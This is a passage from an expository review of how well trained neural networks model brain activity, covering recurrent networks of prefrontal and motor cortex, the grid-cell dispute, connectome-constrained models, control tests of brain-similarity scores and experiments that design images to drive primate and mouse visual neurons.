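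This new hypothesis about prefrontal cortex came from analysing the network. But the network did not fully match the monkeys. Its responses to motion and colour lasted as long as the inputs did, whereas the monkeys' responses faded before the dots disappeared. In one monkey, the activity for colour also overlapped so much with the activity for choice that early filtering of colour remained possible. *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making* (Aoi, Mante and Pillow, 2020) later found that prefrontal activity rotates after an early phase of accumulation, and accumulation along a line does not explain this rotation.

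Another objection is that the network's training algorithm probably does not resemble learning in the brain. *Biologically plausible learning in recurrent neural networks reproduces neural dynamics* (2017) addressed this by training a network on the same task with a more realistic learning rule.

A more serious difficulty is that the recordings are compatible with more than one mechanism. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted linear models directly to monkeys' prefrontal responses and found two that did equally well. In one, the context changed the recurrent dynamics, as in the 2013 network, and in the other it subtly changed the inputs. Prefrontal cortex may therefore receive slightly different inputs in the two contexts after all, and these differences could be enough to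 explain the monkeys' choices.

### Producing a movement

Neurons in motor cortex have complicated responses during a reach, and many do not resemble the activity of any muscle. In *A neural network that finds a naturalistic solution*, Sussillo, Churchland and colleagues (2015) asked whether a circuit that generates muscle commands could produce such responses. They recorded from arm muscles and motor cortex in two monkeys making 27 different reaches, and trained recurrent networks to reproduce only the muscle activity.

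For each monkey, they trained one ordinary network and one "regularised" network, whose objective included penalties that favour simple solutions. Both kinds reproduced the muscle activity equally well, with errors of 7% for one monkey and 3% for the other. But only the regularised network closely resembled motor cortex. Its state rotated during a reach, as the monkeys' neural activity did, and at similar speeds. The table gives the results for one monkey:

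| System | Share of the change in activity that pure rotation explains | Main rotation frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Motor cortex | 60% | 2.1, 1.3 and 0.9 per second |
| Regularised network | 61% | 2.4, 1.6 and 0.9 per second |
| Ordinary network | 35% | 1.3, 0.8 and 0.6 per second |

The researchers also used *canonical correlation analysis*, which finds weighted sums of neurons and weighted sums of units that correlate as strongly as possible. The regularised network's correlation with motor cortex averaged 0.74 over the ten best pairs of sums. Four alternatives, including the ordinary network and an untrained one, scored between 0.49 and 0.59. Because even the untrained network scored at least 0.49, the regularised network's advantage over the alternatives is more informative than its score alone.

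The regularised network had simple dynamics. When the signal to wait ended, its state moved towards a single fixed point and rotated around it. The size and timing of the rotation differed between reaches, and weighted sums of these rotations produced the muscle commands. The ordinary network, by contrast, had a very large number of approximate fixed points.

Producing the right muscle activity is therefore not enough to make a network resemble motor cortex. Sussillo and colleagues suggest that the brain also uses a simple solution, which is plausible, but they added the penalties that favour simplicity themselves. The networks also depended partly on the neural recordings, because the researchers derived the inputs that specified each reach from the monkeys' neural activity before the movement. These inputs cannot explain the whole match, because the untrained network received the correct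 inputs too.

*Motor cortex activity across movement speeds is predicted by network-level strategies* (2022) applied the method to monkeys that pedalled at different speeds. Networks trained to produce the muscle activity at all these speeds arrived at similar solutions that avoided *tangling*. Tangling occurs when nearly identical states lead to very different next states, so a little noise can lead the network to the wrong state. The researchers compared the networks' predictions with motor cortex activity. The networks accounted for single-neuron responses better than muscle activity did. This strengthens the case that motor cortex activity reflects both the commands and what a circuit needs to do to generate them reliably.

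### Reusing parts across tasks

Animals use the same brain for many tasks, so a network trained on one task may be misleading. In *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks*, Yang, Joglekar and colleagues (2019) trained each recurrent network on 20 tasks involving memory, decisions and categories. According to the Simons Foundation's *Multitasking Neural Networks Balance Specialization With Flexibility* (2019), the group originally wanted to understand why the brain has multiple areas.

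After training, the units formed clusters that specialised in different processes. Switching off a cluster impaired only the tasks that needed its process. The network could also do some tasks from combined instructions for other tasks. For example, subtracting one instruction from another can isolate "respond in the opposite direction", which can then be added to a third instruction.

To find out what the clusters do, Driscoll and colleagues calculated the fixed points of networks trained on 15 similar tasks. In one task, the network had to remember a direction and then respond in that direction, and in another it had to respond in the opposite direction. Networks trained on these two tasks stored the direction using a ring of fixed points, with one position on the ring for each direction.

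To test whether both tasks used the same ring, the researchers gradually changed the instruction from one task to the other and recalculated the fixed points at each step. The ring moved smoothly and never broke up, so they counted it as shared. They call such reusable structures *dynamical motifs*. Tasks with different requirements, such as an immediate and a delayed response, sometimes used separate motifs. Tasks also shared motifs in networks that were nearly ten times as large and had no noise, so limited capacity did not cause the sharing.

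Motifs also made learning faster. Driscoll and colleagues trained a network on two tasks, one that required memory and one that required responding in the opposite direction. They froze its weights and let it learn only the instruction for a task that combined both. It learned the combined task about as quickly as a network that had already learned 14 other tasks. Networks trained on tasks that did not include the opposite response learned much more slowly or failed.

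The clusters of units are less general than the motifs. They appeared in networks whose activations could not be negative, but not in networks that allowed negative values. The networks that allowed negative values grouped the tasks in similar ways, but each process involved units throughout the network. Clustering is still a reasonable prediction for brains because neurons cannot have negative firing rates, but the tasks alone do not produce it.

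*A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) reports a similar result. It analysed 20 networks, each trained on five tasks. Activity for four of the tasks lay in largely the same directions. Activity for the fifth, which required memory because it presented the options one after another, lay in nearly separate directions.

All of this evidence comes from artificial networks. For a long time, few recordings could test whether brains also reuse parts across tasks, because training an animal on many tasks takes so much effort. *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* (2025) trained two monkeys to switch between three tasks with common components and found that the tasks used shared directions of neural activity. This supports the idea of reusable parts, but three tasks are far fewer than the 15 or 20 that the networks learned, and shared directions do not prove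 that the brain uses the same fixed points as the networks.

### One task, several solutions

A match between one network and one brain means more if most networks that do the task would also match. Some researchers argue that hard tasks leave few possible solutions, but laboratory tasks are often simple. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained networks on three such tasks, including a version of the motion-and-colour task. For each task, they used 96 network designs, which differed in architecture, activation function, size and regularisation, and trained each design from 30 random starting points. Nearly all of the 2,880 networks per task learned it well.

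The geometry of the networks' activity depended strongly on their design. On the motion-and-colour task, a trained network could resemble an untrained network more than it resembled a trained network with a different activation function. A network may therefore score high on similarity to the brain because it has the right kind of units rather than because it solves the task as the brain does.

The fixed points were much more alike. On the memory task, networks of every design had the arrangement based on the eight corners of a cube. When the task was to produce waves at a chosen frequency, the networks had one fixed point for each frequency, and their state circled around it.

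The agreement was not complete, since the arrangement of fixed points on the motion-and-colour task still varied with the activation function. The simplest architecture accumulated evidence along a single direction, while more elaborate ones spread it over many. The comparison also required networks with the same number of fixed points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues left out those with an unusual number. This excluded less than 10% of the networks on the memory task, but it must have made the solutions look somewhat more uniform.

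Animals differ too. Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, trained rats to judge different features of the same sounds depending on a cue. They showed mathematically that a circuit can do this in three ways. Let i be the push that a pulse of evidence gives to the state, and s the selection vector. The pulse's lasting effect is s·i, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. The difference between contexts 1 and 2 is then

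s₁·i₁ − s₂·i₂ = s̄·(i₁ − i₂) + (s₁ − s₂)·ī

where a bar marks the average over the two contexts. In the last term, the context changes the selection vector, as in Mante and colleagues' network. In the term before it, the context changes the input. That change can push the state directly along the line attractor, or push it in another direction from which the recurrent dynamics carry it to the line. Any mixture of these three will work.

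The rats did the task about equally well, but they used different mixtures of mechanisms. The recordings came from the frontal cortex, according to the University of Edinburgh's *New Nature publication from the Pagan Lab*. The theory also predicted how differences in the rats' behaviour should relate to differences in their neural activity, and the data confirmed this. A network that matches the average rat could therefore be a poor model of every individual, and two networks with different mechanisms could each accurately model a different rat.

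### The dispute over grid cells

As a rat explores a room, each *grid cell* in its entorhinal cortex fires at places that form a regular triangular lattice. Edvard and May-Britt Moser's laboratory reported these cells in 2005. Many neuroscientists think grid cells help with *path integration*, working out one's position from one's own speed and direction.

In 2018, two groups found grid-like activity in networks trained on path integration. In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks to perform spatial localization*, Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei trained networks to output the coordinates of a simulated position. Some units developed repeating patterns of activity, although these were often square rather than triangular. Others fired near walls, as border cells do in animals.

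In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Andrea Banino and others at DeepMind instead trained a network to predict the activity of simulated cells. Some were *place cells*, each of which fires in one part of the room, and others signaled the direction of the head. About a quarter of the units in one layer became grid-like, but only when the researchers used *dropout*, which randomly switches off units during training.

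Ben Sorscher, Surya Ganguli and others offered an explanation in 2019. A network that predicts the responses of place cells must reconstruct them from its own patterns of activity. If the similarity of those responses depends only on the distance between two positions, the most useful patterns are waves across the room. One wavelength dominates if each place cell fires in one spot and is suppressed in a ring around it. If activations also cannot be negative, the best combination is three waves at 60 degrees to each other, which form a triangular lattice.

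In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete challenged the wider conclusion. They trained thousands of networks with different settings. Most learned to track their position accurately, but few developed grids. Grids generally did not develop in networks that had to output coordinates, or in networks with simple place cells that had no inhibitory surround. Triangular grids depended on a surround of a suitable width, and the width that researchers chose determined the spacing of the grid. The networks also did not reproduce the way real grid cells form several groups, called modules, each with its own spacing. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that real place cells do not have the required surround, so researchers had in effect built the grids into the networks.

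Sorscher, Ganguli and others replied in the same year that grids appear reliably when their theory predicts them and don't appear when it doesn't. This defends the theory well, but it does not support the simpler claim that a network will develop grid cells if it learns path integration. The two groups largely agree about which networks develop grids, but they disagree about whether it is reasonable to assume that the brain uses the output code that produces them.

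Later work has looked for objectives that do not need simulated place cells. In 2023, Schaeffer, Fiete and others trained networks without giving them any target positions. The objective rewarded the networks for representing different places differently and each place the same way regardless of route, along with other desirable properties of a spatial code. The networks developed several modules of grid cells. In 2025, Dehong Xu and others argued that triangular grids arise when equal movements in space produce equal changes in neural activity, whatever the direction. Both accounts start from known or proposed advantages of grid cells, so they are better at explaining which properties would favour grids than at showing that any navigating network must have them.

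### Networks that include the brain's anatomy

Some researchers build part of the brain's structure into the network and ask what training adds. In *Evolving the olfactory system with machine learning* (2021), Peter Wang, Guangyu Robert Yang and others modelled the sense of smell in flies. In a fly, each sensory neuron usually has one type of odour receptor, and neurons with the same type send signals to the same cluster, called a glomerulus. Signals then go to a much larger group of neurons called Kenyon cells, each of which receives input from only about seven glomeruli, apparently chosen at random.

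A network that learned to classify odours started with every sensory unit connected to every unit in the next layer. After training, each unit in that layer received signals from only one receptor type. The connections to the simulated Kenyon cells became sparse and disorderly, with about seven strong inputs per cell. When the network could also learn which receptors each sensory unit had, most sensory units ended up with only one type each.

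Wang and colleagues fixed the number of layers and their sizes before training, including the large layer of Kenyon cells, and did not allow negative connections between these layers. They also used artificial odours. Training therefore explains only the pattern of connections that formed under these conditions. Mice have similar olfactory wiring that evolved separately, which makes it more plausible that the task favours this pattern.

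In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Janne Lappalainen and others built a network whose connections between 64 types of neuron came from a *connectome*, a wiring diagram reconstructed from microscope images. The diagram determined which units were connected, how many synapses they shared and whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory. This left only 734 numbers to learn, including the strength of a single synapse for each kind of connection. The researchers trained the network to estimate motion in videos, without using any recordings of neural activity.

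The trained networks agreed with experimental results from 26 earlier studies, including which cell types detect the direction of motion. Motion was a sensible task because biologists already knew that these pathways process it. However, networks with the same wiring and task found different solutions for some cell types when trained from different starting points. In 2025, Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar used simulated circuits to study this problem. They found that networks with the same connectome and task can have quite different activity if the properties of single neurons are unknown, but that recording a small share of the neurons can remove much of the uncertainty.

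Other researchers constrain where units are, rather than how they connect. In visual cortex, neighbouring neurons tend to have similar preferences. V1 contains smooth maps of preferred angles, and later areas contain patches that respond mainly to faces, bodies or places. An ordinary network cannot have such maps because a unit's only position within a layer is the part of the image it responds to.

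In *A unifying framework for functional organization in early and higher ventral visual cortex*, Eshed Margalit, Daniel Yamins and others (2024) gave every unit in a neural network a place on a simulated sheet of cortex. They trained the network using contrastive learning and a term that rewarded nearby units for responding similarly. An early layer developed maps of preferred edge angles like those in V1, including "pinwheels", points around which units preferring different angles are arranged in a circle. A later layer developed patches of units that responded most to particular categories, such as faces.

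The same rule produced different kinds of map in different layers, and these resembled the maps in the corresponding brain areas. This result is more informative than the presence of clusters, because the spatial term guaranteed some clustering. *TopoLM* (2025), by Neil Rathi, Martin Schrimpf and others, applied a similar rule to a language model. Its units formed clusters that resembled the organisation of the human language system, including separate clusters for nouns and verbs.

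## Control tests of what the scores reflect

In Sussillo and colleagues' study of reaching, even an untrained network's activity correlated with motor cortex activity at 0.49 or higher. The network had not learned to produce muscle activity, so something other than a shared solution to the task must contribute to such scores. The fitting may be so flexible that almost any features could score well, or the features may reflect only when the stimuli occurred. A network may also share some visual features with the brain without recognising objects in the same way, or it may contain the brain's features among many others that the brain lacks. Researchers have designed controls for all of these possibilities.

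### Untrained networks

The activations of a network with random weights still carry information about its input. Random filters in a convolutional network, for example, record roughly where a picture contains contrast. A regression on thousands of these activations can often find a weighted sum that tracks a V1 voxel's response fairly well.

How much training adds to the score varies widely. Kell and colleagues' network with random weights predicted auditory cortex less well than a simple filter bank, but an untrained wav2vec 2.0 reached 67% of the trained version's score in two speech areas. Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, examined cases in which training hardly changed the score. They used fMRI responses in areas V1 to V4 from the eight participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset, who had all seen the same 515 photographs at least three times. They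 tested four vision networks, each with trained and with random weights.

In a space with one axis per voxel, a direction is a pattern of voxels whose responses rise and fall together. To find the directions that an area reproduces reliably, Nakamura and colleagues split the repeated responses into two halves, predicted each half from the other and noted which directions the predictions contained. They repeated this for many random splits and gave each direction j a weight ωⱼ that increased with how consistently the direction appeared.

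They then predicted the same responses from a network. For each reliable direction, they calculated a number cⱼ between 0 and 1, the extent to which the direction lies within the space that the predicted responses span. The network's coverage of the k most reliable directions is

coverage(k) = Σⱼ ωⱼcⱼ / Σⱼ ωⱼ

with both sums running from 1 to k.

Two networks can have the same accuracy but different coverage. Suppose 60% of a brain area's variance lies along one direction, 30% along another and 10% along a third. Network A predicts the largest direction perfectly and misses the other two, while network B explains 60% of the variance along each direction. Both explain 60% of the total variance, but B covers all three directions while A covers only one.

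Nakamura and colleagues found 29 pairs in which the trained and random versions of one architecture differed in accuracy by no more than 0.01. The trained version's coverage, averaged over k from 1 to 10, was on average 0.149 higher. When two other people's brains predicted a person's responses with similar accuracy, their average coverage rarely differed by more than 0.035. The trained network's advantage exceeded 0.035 in 21 of the 29 pairs.

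Critics of brain scores can cite this result because prediction accuracy did not distinguish a network trained on a million photographs from an untrained one. Defenders can cite it because training had evidently brought the networks closer to the brain in a way that accuracy was too coarse to show. The study covers only early and intermediate visual areas, where random filters are likely to do best, and the paired comparison used one set of random weights per architecture. Coverage also counts a direction as recovered even if the network predicts activity along it poorly, as with network B, so it complements accuracy but cannot replace it.

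### Timing in language recordings

Language recordings have a problem that separate photographs mostly avoid, because sentences follow each other in a fixed order and brain signals drift. Suppose a voxel's signal drifts for reasons unrelated to the text, and that the drift has a correlation of 0.8 between successive fMRI images, 0.8² = 0.64 between images two steps apart, and so on. A researcher sets aside a random 10% of the images for testing. About 81% of the test images then have both of their neighbours in the training set. Knowing the drift in both neighbours is enough to explain

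2 × 0.8² / (1 + 0.8²) = 78%

of the variance of the drift in the test image, without any information about the text.

During training, the regression fits its weights to the neighbours' brain responses. It predicts similar responses for inputs with similar features, and a language model's activations tend to be similar for neighbouring sentences, which share a topic and much of their context. The prediction for a test sentence will therefore include some of the drift from the sentences around it. If the researcher instead sets aside a block of 100 consecutive images, the middle one is 50 steps from the nearest training image. The correlation in drift is then 0.8⁵⁰, or about 0.00001, so drift in the training data is almost no help in predicting the response to that image.

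Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and others tested for this leak in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), using the three data sets from Schrimpf and colleagues' study. With random splits, a feature that encoded only closeness in time predicted brain activity better than language models did and accounted for most of the variance that the models explained. GPT-2 XL's score of nearly 100% of the noise ceiling came from these data sets, so it is not good evidence of how well the model captures language processing.

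Feghhi and colleagues then switched to blocks of consecutive sentences and focused on fMRI recordings of people reading short passages. Untrained language models still predicted these responses, but they explained nothing beyond the length of each sentence and its position in the passage. Some researchers had taken the predictions as a sign that the transformer architecture itself is brain-like, but an untrained transformer can encode both length and position because its input marks the position of every token. For trained models, sentence length, position and fixed lists of numbers representing each word's meaning accounted for most of the score. Context and sentence structure added a small amount.

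In 2025, Hadidi, Feghhi and others extended the criticism to *word rate*, the number of words in each stretch of the recording. If someone hears nine words during one fMRI image and three during the next, the brain response may differ whatever the words mean. A model's features also reflect word rate if the researcher adds them up over the words heard during each image. Hadidi and colleagues found that position and word rate together were competitive with trained language models at predicting brain responses, and fully accounted for the predictions of untrained ones.

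Several results described earlier depend little or not at all on these confounds. The study that used Whisper to model everyday conversation tested its encoding models on whole conversations left out of the fitting, so neighbouring words could not leak between the fitting and test data. In Nakagi and colleagues' dialogue data, removing the length of each utterance lowered scores far less than removing the words used. Guo and colleagues' mostly English and mostly Chinese models each did better with speakers of the model's main language. Word rate and sentence position cannot easily explain this difference, since they are the same for every model tested on a given set of recordings. Trained language models seem to predict responses to the content of language, mainly to the meanings of words.

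Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, reached a more negative conclusion. This preprint by a single author reanalysed ECoG and MEG recordings with six fairly small language models, the largest of which had 1.7 billion parameters. To count as aligned, a model had to pass four tests:

- It had to predict brain activity better than simple features and better than the best of several severe controls, such as the model's own features shifted in time or random features that vary equally slowly.
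- Its pattern of scores across recording sites had to resemble the pattern that one brain produces when it predicts another.
- Removing a feature such as surprisal had to impair the predictions of the matching brain signal more than those of other signals.
- Its score had to come close to the agreement between brain recordings.

None of the 146 final comparisons passed any of these tests. But even before Jia applied the controls, only 35 of the 414 comparisons in the prediction test had a positive correlation with brain activity. Goldstein and colleagues and others have predicted ECoG responses to a podcast much more successfully, so the data processing may partly explain the poor results. The podcast recordings also failed the test of patterns across sites when one person's brain replaced the model, so a language model's failure on that test is uninformative. Jia acknowledges that severe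 controls can remove some genuine language-related activity and that the result does not extend to larger models. The preprint adds little to the case against language models in general, but it provides a useful list of tests that a claim of shared mechanism would have to pass.

### Texture and shape

In vision, a network might predict responses in IT because both systems represent the textures of objects, such as fur or feathers, rather than their overall shape. Researchers test this with synthetic images that contain the features of a photograph in a scrambled arrangement. A common method, which *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* attributes to Gatys and others, uses a network trained to recognise objects. For every pair of filters i and j in a layer, it multiplies their activations F at each position x and adds up the results:

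Gᵢⱼ = Σₓ Fᵢ(x) Fⱼ(x)

The method then adjusts the pixels of a new image until these sums match those of the photograph. Each sum covers all positions, so it records that fur and a dark, round edge occur together, but not where they occur. A new image of a dog may therefore have an eye beside its tail.

People notice immediately when the features of an image are scrambled. Jagadeesh and Gardner (2022), in *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*, used fMRI to test whether the areas of human visual cortex that respond most to particular categories distinguish natural images from scrambled ones. Activity in these areas differed between object categories but did not distinguish a natural image from its scrambled counterparts. Networks trained on ImageNet were similarly insensitive to how features were arranged.

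*Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* reports a similar result for macaques. The animals saw new objects whose shape, texture and pose varied independently. IT neurons responded to both shape and texture, but texture was easier to decode from their activity. The researchers also used the recorded responses to decide which of two objects was more like a third, when one had the same shape and the other the same texture. The responses favoured the texture match about as strongly as networks did.

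Vision networks are often criticised for preferring texture, since people rely much more on shape. These findings count that preference in the networks' favour as models of IT, because IT seems to share it. They also limit what an IT score can show, because if neither system represents the arrangement of an object's parts at this stage, a network could predict IT well and still recognise objects quite differently from a person. Jagadeesh (2022) suggests in his dissertation, *Texture and object representation for human visual perception*, that visual cortex provides a set of complex features, which attention and the task at hand then select and combine. The part of human vision that depends on arrangement would come later, and most comparisons do not include it.

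IT may be sensitive to the form of objects, however. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* describes an experiment in which neurons' responses guided two image generators. Guided this way, one generator tended to produce textures and the other objects. The balance shifted gradually towards the object generator from earlier to later stages of the ventral stream. The generators also differed in architecture and training, so the experiment cannot show which property of the images the later neurons preferred.

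### Language models and monkey cortex

Language models can predict how human visual cortex responds to a photograph if they receive a caption instead of the picture. Some researchers have taken this as a sign that language shapes human vision. If so, the same models should do worse in an animal without language. Conwell, McMahon and colleagues (2025), in *Monkey See, Model Knew*, made this comparison with fMRI recordings of four people and electrode recordings of six macaques, all of whom had seen the same 1,000 photographs. The language models' features for each photograph were an average over five captions. The average encoding scores were:

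| Area | Vision models | Language models | Vision models trained with captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human occipitotemporal cortex, which includes later ventral areas | 0.365 | 0.332 | 0.365 |
| Macaque IT | 0.441 | 0.338 | 0.415 |
| Human early visual cortex | 0.335 | 0.178 | 0.333 |
| Macaque V1 (one animal) | 0.341 | 0.107 | 0.348 |

The language models predicted responses in macaque IT about as well as in the later human areas. They did much worse in early visual cortex in both species, so their success in later areas was not just due to flexible fitting. Language models that predicted one species better also tended to predict the other better (rank correlation 0.64).

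Conwell and colleagues also predicted the human responses from macaque IT, the best vision model and the best language model together. Macaque IT and at least one of the models shared about 67% of the explainable variance. Only the vision model explained another 18.4%, and only the language model explained the remaining 14.6%. If language made human visual cortex different from a monkey's, the language model should have explained more of the variance not shared with macaque IT than the vision model did.

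Conwell and colleagues conclude that captions reflect regularities of the visual world, such as which things occur together, and that primates learn these regularities by looking. This is the most natural reading of the similar scores, but language could still have a smaller effect. Vision models outscored language models by 0.10 in macaque IT but by only 0.03 in people. Conwell and colleagues note that this difference could come from the recordings, since fMRI includes later activity and feedback, while their main macaque analysis covered only the first 150 milliseconds. Language models also explained slightly more of the specifically human variance than vision models did in some areas, including one that responds to bodies.

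### Predicting the network from the brain

A network can predict every neuron in a brain area and still be very different from it. Suppose a network has three unrelated units, a, b and c, and a brain area has two neurons, one that responds like a and one that responds like a + b. Weighted sums of the units predict both neurons perfectly. The neurons also predict a and b perfectly, since subtracting the first neuron's response from the second's gives b, but they contain no information about c. The usual test, which only predicts neurons from units, would give this network a perfect score however many units like c it had.

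Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, measured how well recordings from macaque IT predict the activations of network units. Networks that explained about 50% of the variance in IT often contained many units that the recordings could not predict. York University's announcement of the journal version, *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), says the researchers used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, such as bears, cars and faces, and 300 outlines, drawings and other artistic versions.

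Muzellec and Kar tested whether the missing features seemed absent only because electrodes record a small sample of IT neurons. They predicted one monkey's neurons from another's, which worked about equally well in both directions. If the electrodes in one animal had missed IT neurons that carry these features, some neurons in the other animal should also have been hard to predict. The test is convincing unless the electrodes missed the same kinds of neuron in both animals, which is possible if the electrodes were in similar places.

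In the networks' defence, a model may also contain more than the brain area it models, since a network trained to distinguish a thousand categories, including many breeds of dog, may need features that a macaque does not. These additional units seem to be less relevant to how primates recognise objects. In an earlier report, *Beyond One-Way Mapping*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) found that the units IT predicted best were better at predicting how people and macaques discriminate between objects than the units IT predicted worst (p < 0.05). Monkey neurons that other monkeys' neurons predicted well had the same advantage.

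The best-predicted units may also be the ones that most networks learn. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* compared 162 models and found that those with more widely shared dimensions predicted macaque IT better (r = 0.74).

The mismatch varies across networks. In a report on a talk by Muzellec, Dodaro (2026, *CIAN Seminars*) states that larger networks and networks trained on a single task predict IT better but are harder to predict from it, whereas training on several behaviourally relevant tasks improves the match in both directions. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* changed the geometry of a contrastive network directly by adding a term to its objective that concentrated the variance of one layer in fewer directions. The share of variance in the units that IT could explain rose from 12% to 29%.

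The network also became worse at predicting IT. The paper calls this loss modest and reports that a combined score, the harmonic mean of the two directions' scores, rose from about 20% to 31%. If that score was calculated from the averages given, the share of IT variance that the network explained must have fallen from roughly half or more to about a third. Much of the greater symmetry would then have come from making the network simpler, and only part from making it more like IT.

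### Relations between brain areas

Most comparisons score one network layer against one brain area at a time. Höfling and colleagues also tested whether the layer relates to all the other areas as that brain area does. They used one person's activity in an area, such as V1, to predict another person's activity in every visual area, including V1. The resulting list of scores is the area's *alignment pattern*. They then used a network layer to predict the same areas and correlated its list of scores with the brain area's.

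Suppose V1 in one person predicts V1, V2, V4 and a motion area in another with scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3. A model layer that scores 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on these areas has nearly the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.99. A second layer that scores 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7 predicts V1 better, but its pattern has a correlation of about −0.1 with that of V1. The second layer seems to contain features for all of visual cortex rather than features specific to V1.

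The patterns were very consistent between people and differed from area to area. For V1, V2, V3 and three later areas, they also resembled the anatomical connections between areas in scans of 1,065 other people, so they probably reflect a real feature of how visual cortex is organised. None of the 47 models matched an area's pattern as closely as another person's brain did. V-JEPA 2, a family of self-supervised video models, had the highest overall scores on the usual measures but matched the patterns of most areas poorly.

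Höfling and colleagues present the test as an extension of the NeuroAI Turing Test, which compares a model's score with the agreement between brains. They do not conclude that the usual scores are worthless. V-JEPA 2 may be an excellent tool for predicting how visual cortex will respond to a new video, even though one of its layers predicts many areas. But this matters for a claim that the layer computes what V1 computes, because V1 should predict later areas less well than it predicts itself.

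The test assumes that a model of V1 should be a single layer with V1's features and little else. A layer that contained all of V1's features along with many others would fail, much as a network with many extra units fails when researchers try to predict it from IT. Both results are compatible with networks having learned much of what visual cortex represents, but they are evidence against the idea that any layer of current networks is a model of one particular area.

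## Experiments that intervene on stimuli or on the model

In most of the studies described so far, researchers chose the stimuli without considering what any model would predict for them. A network can predict responses to such stimuli for the wrong reason, because many features of natural images occur together. Suppose a V4 neuron responds only to curved outlines, and that across photographs the amount of curved outline correlates at 0.95 with the amount of smooth shading. A model that uses only shading will predict the neuron's responses to photographs almost as well as a model that uses only curves. But if a researcher uses the shading model to design the image that should excite the neuron most, the image may contain a lot of shading and no curves, in which case the neuron will hardly respond.

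Intervening on the stimulus lets researchers test a model on stimuli for which its predictions are extreme and in which features that usually occur together may occur separately. They can also intervene on the model by removing the parts that most resemble the brain and measuring how much worse the model does its task.

### Designing images for neurons in V4

In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) designed images to control neurons in macaque V4. An early version, *Neural Population Control via Deep ANN Image Synthesis* (2018), explains the procedure, a closed loop that starts and ends with recordings from the same neurons.

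Two monkeys first saw 640 images of computer-rendered objects while electrodes recorded from 75 sites in V4. The researchers fitted an encoding model for each site, using features from AlexNet's third convolutional layer. This model gives a predicted response f(x) for any image x, including images that no monkey has seen. A computer can also calculate how much a small change to each pixel would raise or lower the prediction. These values form the *gradient*, ∇f(x). Starting from random pixels, gradient ascent repeatedly updates the image:

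x ← x + η∇f(x)

Here η sets the step size. If the gradient is 2 for one pixel and −1 for another, the step brightens the first pixel and darkens the second by half as much. The network and the encoding model stay fixed while the image changes. After 700 steps, the researchers had an image that should excite the site strongly if the model was right. They showed it to the monkey on a later day.

In the early version, 62 sites gave reliable recordings across days. For 41 of them, at least one of five designed images produced a stronger response than any of the 640 original images. A larger and more varied set of original images would probably have included some that excited the neurons more, so some things a monkey sees in daily life may excite them at least as much as the designed images do.

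Bashivan and colleagues also tried to excite one site while keeping all the others at baseline. This was a stricter test of the model because most of the sites responded to overlapping parts of the visual field. An image could not isolate the target just by leaving the other sites' regions blank, so the model had to predict correctly how neighbouring neurons differ. In the early version, the optimisation found no suitable image for about a third of the sites. For the rest, the images generally reduced activity at the other sites while the target still responded strongly, but the separation was only partial. In 2019, Bashivan and colleagues still described their control of whole populations as imperfect, though better than anyone had achieved before.

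### Searching without an encoding model

A search that uses no encoding model can also find images that evoke strong responses, so a strong response to a designed image is not enough to show that an encoding model is right. In 2019, Carlos Ponce, Margaret Livingstone and others evolved images for neurons in macaque IT using a *generator*, a network that turns a list of numbers into an image. In each round, they showed the monkey a batch of images and recorded a neuron's responses. A genetic algorithm then kept the lists whose images had evoked the strongest responses, recombined them and made small random changes to create the next batch. Some of the final images resembled animals or familiar people, and others had no obvious subject. In *XDream*, Xiao and Kreiman (2020) evaluated the method more systematically on units of convolutional networks instead of neurons.

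This search still depends on a network, because the generator limits which images it can find. According to *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, this generator had learned to reconstruct images from the activations of an object-recognition network. The 2026 experiment *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* therefore compared a texture generator with an object generator. A search succeeded if the neuron's response rose significantly above its starting level:

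| Area | Texture generator | Object generator |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 searches | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior IT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

The final images from the two generators looked different as a whole but often shared a local feature, such as a curved edge in the same position. Posterior IT responded to textures first and showed a preference for objects later. When the researchers ran the same searches on units of convolutional networks, the texture generator produced higher activations at every layer, including the final object-classification layer. Networks and IT both favour texture in some tests, but here posterior IT showed a preference for objects that the networks did not.

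### Testing the method in mice

Bashivan and colleagues took their features from a network trained to recognise objects. In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019) instead trained a small convolutional network directly on recordings from mouse V1. Their experiment is a good test of whether a model that accurately predicts responses to photographs also does so for designed images.

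A microscope recorded fluorescence from more than 2,000 neurons in each of five mice while the animals saw 5,000 photographs. The researchers trained the network overnight and used gradient ascent to design an image for each of 150 neurons per mouse. Over the next few days, they showed these images to the same mice, along with others that should also excite the neurons. One comparison used a *Gabor patch*, a set of stripes that fades out at the edges, which is the textbook description of what V1 neurons prefer. The researchers also searched 5,000 new photographs for the best natural image:

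| Comparison image | Neurons responding more to the designed image | Significantly more to the designed image | Significantly more to the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best image for a linear model | 569 of 750 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor patch | 131 of 150 | 93 | 2 |
| Best photograph, cropped to the same area | 114 of 150 | 52 | 11 |
| The same photograph, uncropped | 102 of 150 | 62 | 11 |

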